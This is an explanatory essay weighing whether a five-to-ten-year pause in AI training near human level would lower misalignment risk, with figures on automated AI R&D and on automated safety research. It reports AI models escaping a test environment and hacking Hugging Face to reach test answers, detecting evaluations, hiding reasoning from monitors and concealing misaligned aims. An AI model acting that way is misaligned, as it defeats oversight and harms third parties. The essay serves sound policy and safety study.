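# Pausing AI training near human level: whether it would lower misalignment risk, and what a five-to-ten-year pause would require

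## What would be paused, and what does "near human level" mean?

A pause in AI training is a proposed halt to building AI models more capable than those that already exist. Its proponents mostly worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Operators can usually find and correct misalignment in a system much weaker than they are, but in systems that can outwork and outplan them, it could lead to misaligned takeover, in which AI systems seize a large share of power against their developers' intentions. In a coordinated pause, the most far-reaching form of the proposal, several governments adopt the halt together and enforce it on every developer under their authority. Much of the debate concerns a halt at about the point where AI can do the work of skilled people, including AI researchers, because AI systems could then build their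 own successors.

### Training, running and research

Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs on a very large body of examples. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Engineers measure both in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token. As an illustration, training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Writing a thousand-token answer with that model would take about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so the training run would take as much arithmetic as about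 sixty billion answers.

A government could therefore forbid large training runs while still letting people use existing models, and most proposals would do roughly that. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on careers and AI risk, pointed out in a 2026 podcast episode that ChatGPT and Claude would go on working as they do now. Businesses could keep finding uses for them, and researchers could keep studying them.

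FLOP can be counted, so a regulator can set a compute threshold, which limits the total that one training run may use. But capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of computing yields. If better methods doubled this efficiency in a year, a model that needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP in January would need only 10^26 by December, which would bring it within a limit of 10^26. 80,000 Hours cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones but had reportedly used a fraction of the computing power.

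Inference also feeds back into training. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its busiest internal platform, according to its own figure, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. These agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Everything they do is inference, and much of it produces better ways to train the next model. A rule that covered only training runs would let this work continue.

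Such work is usually called AI R&D automation, but definitions vary. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. By that standard, automation has been under way for years. In the stricter sense, automated AI R&D means that AI systems themselves do the research and engineering that produces their successors. Advocates of a pause have this stricter sense in mind when they warn of a fast takeoff, which is a transition within months from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every task. They fear a loop in which better AI does better research, which produces still better AI sooner. Nobody knows whether this loop would cause runaway growth in capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington,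 acknowledges that even full automation might only keep capability growing at its present rate, and that a shortage of data could hold growth below that.

### Who stops

People use the word "pause" for four arrangements, which differ in who stops and in who could make them stop.

A company can pause alone, but it loses ground to competitors. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, a month's pause now gives competitors about a month, but if AI could do all of a competitor's research, thousands of copies working around the clock might gain several months in the same time. No one has yet observed that situation, but competitive pressure has already affected OpenAI's rules. In 2025 it changed its safety framework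 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Companies can also stop together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper of September 2023 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out how this could work in five steps:

1. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, have them tested for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
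2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers hear of the failure, from the company itself, from a public announcement or from an auditor that they share, and they stop work on similar models too.
4. During the stop the developer contains the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
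5. Work resumes only when the developers meet certain safety thresholds.

This scheme would restrict existing products more than most. Developers would limit access to similar models that customers already use. They therefore could not publish a frontier model's parameters, because no one can recall a published model. Developers would also stop publishing related research, though Alaga and Schuett are less sure that developers should stop doing the research.

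Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a stop, or how similar two models must be for the failure of one to halt the other, and their scheme needs both definitions. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% thought that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open. The scheme also depends on reliable tests. When outside researchers tested Astra in 2026, the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, according to 80,000 Hours, and good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of safety.

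Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get the companies to pause. The companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or submit to a single auditor and all pause if one model fails. A law could also require developers to run the tests and to pause when a model fails. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law one of the main obstacles, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break it.

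Under such a law, a state stops its own companies. It can fine a company that continues, and companies that obey a statute have much less to fear from antitrust law than companies that agree among themselves to stop. But the law does not bind developers in other countries, so a state that stops alone risks falling behind other states, just as a company that stopped alone risked falling behind its competitors.

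A coordinated pause by several states would address that problem, but each government would need a way to verify that the others keep the rules. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Slowing and pausing are different requests, but public statements often treat them as the same. IFP finds the now popular word "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. In its own version, regulators would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and steer computing power and staff elsewhere once a company crossed one. AI might still improve much faster under that policy than it does today.

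Proposed pauses have grown longer as their aims have become more ambitious. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Half a year later, Alaga and Schuett's paper proposed that a pause begin when a model failed its tests and last until the problem was fixed. By July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Also in 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, spoke of spreading development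 over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look*. The plan would have companies scale up slowly under supervision rather than stop entirely. It covers all development up to superintelligence, whereas the 2023 letter was about the next model.

### Why human level is a band

Human-level AI usually means AI that does most jobs as well as skilled people. It has no single arrival date, because AI systems are good at very different things from people. Anthropic's researchers found that their models now significantly outperform humans given the same fixed time to speed up the training of an AI model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate on a benchmark for reproducing the results of published papers rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

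The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's product is at least as good as one from a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects. The best system at the benchmark's release had met it on 2.5%. Despite this steep rise, Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six.

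With abilities this uneven, the date when AI reaches "human level" depends on the marker used, and authors use different ones. The broadest marker covers work in general. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses a common version, describing artificial general intelligence as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. A narrower marker is the full automation of AI R&D, which a system could reach while still being poor at other tasks, such as drawing floor plans. Forecasters usually split AI R&D into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth running, and IFP judges the evidence of progress clearer for engineering.

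The third marker is the automation of all safety work. It determines when people could reasonably hand off safety research and decisions to AI systems that they can no longer keep up with or check. There is little evidence on how close AI is to this. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%, each with five to seven days. Two people and one problem make a very small sample. The problem also favored AI because its results could be scored, and AI has advanced fastest where a machine can check the answer. Much safety work has no clear correct answer, and IFP notes that such gains may not carry over to work of that kind.

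If governments waited for AI to do most jobs before pausing, AI R&D might already be automated, and a fast takeoff could begin before the pause. But if they paused earlier, when AI R&D was nearly automated, the models available during the pause might not yet be competent at safety work.

### How near the band is

The most direct evidence on the R&D marker is an index Anthropic published in September 2026 of how much of its own AI R&D Claude performs. It uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No area that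 Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and they don't measure how much each piece of work contributed to a better model.

Whether this has sped up progress is a separate question, and the answer changed in the autumn. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. A fuller, unpublished version was less firm. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in that version was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible.

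METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR divided the rate at which this number had risen since October 2025 by the rate before then. The table gives the result alongside the other figures in circulation, some of them from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

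| Quantity | Value | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Estimate from measured scores |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Estimates from measured scores |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Estimate from measured scores |
| METR's overall view of Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Judgement |
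| Share of the speed-up that is due to AI | About 80% | Guess, by METR's own description |
| Staff members' view of their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal poll |

METR gives the poll very little weight because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two weaknesses that METR concedes in its own estimate: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

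Still, METR had data that others lacked. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August, while METR's sample included models that Anthropic had not released. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR told readers the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace was probably borderline when it was made, and by October it was more likely wrong than right, at least for Anthropic and for tasks with clear specifications.

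The pace can double while humans still do the most important work. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assistance and much less from autonomous work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Yet in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

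Models are further from human level on ordinary work. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The six included the two models that lead its capabilities index.

Forecasts for the R&D marker fall within a few years of one another. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by 2028, and that a simple forecasting model from METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. The company leaders have an interest in the early date, and the model extrapolates from present trends. METR's autumn investigation found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. However, METR is not confident in this finding, and its view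 of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

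## How could a pause lower the risk of misaligned AI?

If AI systems can do all of AI R&D by about 2028, as some company leaders expect, people may soon afterwards hand safety research and decisions to AI systems whose work they can no longer check. Supporters of a pause want this handoff to come later, with better evidence about the systems that would take over. A pause could help in several ways, but these depend on one another. Extra years do little good unless people spend them on safety work, and adding a large workforce of AI researchers won't help much if nobody can tell whether its results are honest.

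### Time and effort before the handoff

Most obviously, a pause would give developers more calendar time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of models will be safe, even if AI systems do most or all of the safety research. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) An AI workforce may get far more done in a month than a human one, but it will still get more done if it has two years.

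Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, thinks three months is nowhere near enough. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he expects developers to have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different architecture. Three restarts of four months each, for example, would add a year. Safety measures can also lengthen training itself. If a safe model needs more computing than an unsafe one, it takes longer to train on the same chips.

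The AI Futures Project therefore proposes spending most of the extra time near human level. In its scenario without government action, AI matches top human experts at essentially every profession in 2030, and superintelligence follows the same year. Its *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a slower path in which AI reaches that expert level in the mid-2030s and development of more capable systems then stops completely for several years. Kokotajlo also told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare, which would matter even if the technical problem turned out to be easy.

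Carlsmith doubts that a pause should be thought of as one long stop. He would have regulators approve each new level of capability separately, with standards that still apply at the next level, because solving one generation's safety problems may not solve the next generation's. The time gained would then be split across several periods.

How much this time would help depends on how many people and chips work on safety. A company racing to release its next model uses most of its staff and chips to make that model more capable, and a ban on training more capable models would leave many of them without their main task. Some would move to safety research. But most proposals would still allow companies to sell existing models, so a company could instead move its idle staff to new products. The share working on safety would rise reliably only if governments required or funded safety work.

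Carlsmith points out that a single company that drops out of the race could also move its staff to safety work, but it would give up much less by moving them during a coordinated pause.

### Human-level AI as labour and as test subject

Many people who favour a pause would rather wait for human-level AI than stop now. According to Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, their two main reasons are that AI does not become catastrophically dangerous until after that point and that human-level AI will help with safety research. He disagrees that waiting is better, but much of the case for a pause near human level depends on the second reason. Carlsmith considers human safety researchers too scarce and too slow, and he sees automated safety research as the main use for the time a pause would gain.

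Kokotajlo suspects that even a decade would be too short if humans did all the research. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough. Taken literally, that speed would give each AI a century of thinking per calendar year. But an experiment that needs a month of computing would still take a month, so the research as a whole would speed up by much less than a hundred times.

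His team's plan begins by assuming that the AI systems doing the research may be untrustworthy. Independently trained systems monitor one another while teams of people try to defeat the safeguards. Researchers then use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to build expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation. Vast numbers of those systems do safety research meant to produce successors that people can understand much better or even prove safe. The plan depends most on making the expert-level systems honest. If developers fail at this without noticing, the systems will produce large amounts of research that looks helpful but that humans cannot check, and a longer pause would only produce more of it.

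Dickens objects that an AI capable of speeding up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and will probably be better at the latter because improvements in capability are easier to measure. If he is right, the same workforce could bring the danger sooner. The labour argument therefore depends on a pause that restrains automated capabilities research as well as large training runs.

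Human-level systems would also be useful test subjects. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Reed's summary of his June 2026 interview, he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Researchers could learn more about that transition from human-level AI than from today's weaker models. For instance, they could plant a flaw in a human-level system and see whether their methods find it. Still, a pause at human level would yield no evidence from superhuman systems, since nobody would have one to test.

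A pause could also give more people access to roughly human-level systems. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors concedes that it may be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy for a handoff, but hopes that many people would make progress if they had such systems for many years. In a takeoff lasting months, only a few company employees might work with such a system before it became obsolete.

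### Watching systems before trusting them

People usually decide how far to trust a colleague by watching that person's work over months or years. In a fast takeoff, people might have only a few months to watch the first AI models good enough for a handoff before having to decide whether to trust them. What developers had learned from weaker models might not apply to these models.

A pause would give people more time to observe how AIs behave, which matters more as AIs take on longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Kokotajlo thinks their goal was probably just a high score. Developers now train models mostly on tasks that are graded after a day or less, so people are likely to notice a misaligned aim quickly. Kokotajlo expects later systems to run whole companies, with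 goals such as annual profit. An AI whose tasks take a year could not finish even one during a three-month takeoff. With two extra years, people could watch many copies finish such tasks, fix whatever went wrong, and repeat the exercise.

A longer trial is much less informative about a system that hides its aims. Kokotajlo doubts quick fixes mainly because a capable model may realise that it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Both an aligned model and a patient misaligned one would behave well over two years. More time would help with such a model only if researchers used it to develop ways of checking more than behaviour, for example by reading a model's internal workings.

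According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said in September 2026 that monitoring models' reasoning was becoming less useful, because models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress more broadly. A pause would prevent further decline, since developers would not be training models that were even harder to monitor.

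### Racing and theft

A developer in a race has a reason to skip tests, because competitors may move ahead while it waits for the results. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the AI Futures plan as essentially an arms control deal that removes this reason. Under it, the United States and China could each take the time they needed to become confident in their systems, without worrying that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

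Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show how much each country's decision to rush depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose a government thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if its own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing then lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is going to rush anyway, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival holds back.

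In the second case, holding back is the better choice under a mild extra assumption, that the government places at least a small value on a future led by its rival. If a future led by its own country is worth 1, a rival-led future is worth v, extinction is worth 0, and the shared future is worth the average of the two countries' futures, then rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is larger whenever v is above about 0.11. So a government that considers a rival-led future only an eighth as good as its own should still wait, if it trusts the rival to wait too. Carlsmith adds that the argument fails for a government that doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever the others do.

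Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under an internationally coordinated halt, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and high under either an American national project to win the race or light regulation like today's. These ratings are their own judgements and are based on a halt that lasts until there is justified confidence that it is safe to resume, which they say could take decades.

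A pause would also give companies time to protect their models' weights (parameters). Anyone who steals the weights of a human-level model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Thieves not bound by the pause could use it for AI R&D, and one successful theft could undo much of the pause's benefit. Security measures restrict who may work with the model and how, which slows a company's own staff, so a company in a race has reason to put them off.

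Anthropic's conduct in May 2025 may be an example. It announced that it had implemented the protections for ASL-3, the third level of its own safety scale. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that about a week earlier the company had relaxed the level's requirements, so that the protections no longer had to stop theft by employees with any access to systems that process the model weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not so sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access. The timing fits the idea that the company was rushing to meet its own standard, but it doesn't show that competition was the reason.

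Nobody has a settled method for protecting model weights against the strongest attackers. Barnett and Scher list how to do this as an open research question, along with how to protect algorithmic secrets, the methods that make a model capable. The AI Futures plan would publish those methods so that outside scientists could find dangerous practices. Critics of the plan replied that this openness works against security, and that people might use the methods to make dangerous versions of models whose weights are already public. If the critics are right, spending several years securing the newest weights would provide less protection than it appears to.

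### How much risk might two extra years remove?

In 2025 a supporter of a short pause tried to quantify the gain from time and effort, in an online exchange with someone who doubted that a one-year pause would help. Their personal estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause human extinction within 30 years were similar, at 4% for the sceptic and about 6% for the supporter. The supporter multiplied three other personal estimates to get this figure: an 85% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 30% chance of misaligned takeover if it does, and a 25% chance that takeover leads to extinction.

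The supporter argued that once AI systems can do all of AI R&D, people might by default have only a few more months to work on alignment before a handoff or something worse. The supporter guessed that between 3% and 20% of the effort in those months would go to the safety work that matters, and used 7% as a typical value. A two-year pause focused mostly on alignment might raise this to 70%. That would provide about ten times as much time and ten times the share of effort, with AI systems at a critical level of ability available throughout. Earlier safety research would also help, but it might not carry over to the new systems, and no AI of that level would have accelerated it. The supporter concluded that the pause would cut the risk of takeover "by around 1/2 or maybe 1/3", which would lower a 30% risk to about 15% or 20%.

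The conclusion comes with several conditions. The pause should start when AI can automate all safety-relevant work, and it should halt only the growth of general capability. Companies could continue to deploy their models and perhaps make them cheaper and faster. The pause should happen only if developers lack alignment methods robust enough for a quick handoff. It should last only long enough to leave at least 2.5 years between the automation of AI R&D and AI that is far superhuman. The world would need about 26 months of delay if that gap would be four months by default, and none if it would be 2.5 years anyway.

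Ten times the effort for ten times as long gives 100 times the work, but nobody knows how quickly risk falls as work increases. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in work removes the same fraction r of the remaining risk. Then k times the work reduces a 30% risk to 30% × (1 − r)^(log10 k), which is 30% × (1 − r)^2 for 100 times the work.

| Share of remaining risk removed by each tenfold increase (assumed) | Risk after 10 times the work | Risk after 100 times the work |
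|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 24% |
| 30% | 21% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | 7.5% |

The same pause therefore lowers the risk by 6 percentage points in the first row and 22.5 in the last. For the pause to halve the risk, which is the supporter's more optimistic figure, each tenfold increase must remove about 29% of the remaining risk. For it to cut the risk by a third, each must remove about 18%.

The other inputs matter less. With a default safety share of 3% instead of 7%, the middle row's final risk falls from 15% to 13%, and with a share of 20% it rises to 17%. If "a few months" means four months instead of 2.4, two years is six times as long as the default instead of ten times, and the final risk is 16%. The case for the pause therefore depends mainly on the returns to safety research, and the evidence on those is limited.

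Under the formula, each additional year of pause also reduces the risk by less than the year before. In the middle row, a ten-year pause would leave a risk of about 11%, compared with 15% after a two-year pause. But research may not progress so smoothly. If alignment depends on a discovery that takes six years, a ten-year pause could provide nearly all of the benefit and a two-year pause almost none. Kokotajlo expects repeated restarts, which suggests that at least some of the progress will come in sudden advances like this.

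Longer pauses would also leave some risk, according to two estimates. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The first plan also assumes far more political will, so the difference can't be attributed to the ten years alone. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, a broader category than takeover, even if governments carry out his team's plan.

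The sceptic in the 2025 exchange thought that little useful safety research would happen during a pause. Good safety research, the sceptic argued, needs a feedback loop in which developers build new systems, people use them in the real world and researchers learn from what goes wrong, and a pause would break that loop. The supporter replied that a pause on capability alone would leave people free to use and study existing systems, and that a fast takeoff would damage the loop more, since each generation of models would be replaced before anyone had learned much from it. The reply is convincing for problems that appear at human level, but the sceptic's point stands for problems that only a more capable system would reveal.

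### If takeoff is slow

Most of the supporter's gain comes from assuming that people would otherwise have only a few months. The same illustration can show what happens if they have longer. The assumptions are that each tenfold increase in work removes 30% of the remaining risk, that the risk is 30% when people have 2.4 months at 7% effort, and that a pause adds two years at 70% effort.

| Default time from automated AI R&D to far superhuman AI | Risk without a pause | Risk with a two-year pause |
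|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | 30% | 15% |
| 1 year | 23% | 15% |
| 2.5 years | 20% | 14% |
| 5 years | 18% | 14% |

The pause lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points in the fastest takeoff, but by only about 6 when people would have had 2.5 years anyway. In that slower case, putting 70% of the effort into safety throughout the 2.5 years would achieve the same result without a pause. In the fastest takeoff, putting 70% of the effort into safety without extra time would leave the risk at 21%.

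The formula treats time and effort as interchangeable, which probably makes adding effort without adding time look more effective than it is. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so doubling the staff does not halve the wait. Even so, someone who expects a slow takeoff has good reason to favor regulating companies' safety spending over halting training.

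The supporter responded by proposing a conditional slowdown. Forecasters would track how much AI was accelerating research, estimate when the important milestones would arrive, and call for a slowdown only if the gap between them looked shorter than 2.5 years. The measurements they would need are still rough. METR's estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with the method, and even an exact figure for today would not be enough to predict how fast progress will be once AI does all of the research. If the default takeoff lasts only four months, a government that waits two months for clearer data will lose half its time to act.

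## Would researchers make enough progress in the time gained?

Some critics think researchers would waste much of a pause. One critic in 2023 and the sceptic in the 2025 exchange both argued that a pause would stop researchers from learning from the failures of new models. A halt in 2023 would have left researchers testing ideas on GPT-4, which the first critic believed developers could already align fairly well.

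As evidence the critic offered the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments, and in the critic's view very little of this helped with the language models that came later. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers in 2019 had nothing like GPT-4, while a pause in 2023 would have let them keep it. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, held that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models of the day. (He then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic.)

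Still, researchers have learned things from later models that they could not have learned from GPT-4. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, behaved on similar hacking problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model speculated in 43% of sampled runs about other agents that might be present and how to contact them. GPT-4 could not work alone for nearly long enough to show a problem like that. A pause in 2023 would have delayed both the problem and the chance to study it.

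The objection is weaker against a pause near human level, because researchers would keep the systems they most need to understand. The 2023 critic even agreed that a fast takeoff would be terrible for feedback, but expected a slow one, partly because each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in computing power. That reasoning is about the returns to bigger training runs, and it doesn't settle how quickly methods would improve once AI does the research. Someone who agrees with the critic about feedback, but expects automated AI R&D to bring a fast takeoff, has a reason to want a pause. (The critic also feared secret projects and a rush when the pause ended, which are separate problems.)

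That leaves the failures that only superhuman systems would show. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a more capable misaligned model has more strategies available, so researchers have more to test for and each strategy is harder to detect. For example, a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately steer its own training, which a human-level model may be unable to do. Researchers could prepare for this through theoretical work, but on superhuman systems they would be roughly where the field was in 2019.

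### What automated researchers have managed so far

Progress during a pause would also depend on how good AI systems are at safety research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research tasks and got very different results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked Claude to reduce ten known failures in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the three did the work at Anthropic, one as a research fellow. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour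 on one chip, receive a score and post the result for the others to build on. The rules barred the copies from training the small model to imitate a stronger one.

A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. For example, raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 was perfect, closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so Claude could not win by excelling at a single test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

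For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But in two single runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience and could spend up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and Claude took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

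Chen and colleagues rightly decline to call this a direct comparison. The humans never saw their ideas tested and could not revise them, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods received scores with ordinary random error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The unseen benchmark guards against this bias in testing whether the methods work at all, so the evidence that they work is much stronger than the evidence for the size of Claude's lead over the humans. In a fairer test of human judgement, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which Claude chose its own direction.

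Another trial is closer to what a pause would need, because a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in capability (156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index), the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that supplied the final score.

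In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers as tasks with no score to improve. One paper was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was given before. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and further credit for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

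The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although the human team had to patch one bug in the software that ran the agents. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, mostly because of poor decisions about what to try. The agent working on personas set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the work.

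Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared. Both models now have successors, and it's hard to predict which weaknesses will last. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors.

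### Failures that nobody has measured

Claude succeeded with the ten failures largely because people had already identified them and built tests for them. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call such tasks "crisp", meaning that experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right. "Fuzzy" tasks lack clear criteria, and the most troublesome are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding whether test results show that a new model is safe may well be one of these.

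OpenAI built a test for the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack happened. The test planted an easier target outside the assigned task and checked whether the model attacked it. On the hardest problems, GPT-5.6 Sol with its production safeguards turned off attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, so Astra's result is some evidence of a general improvement.

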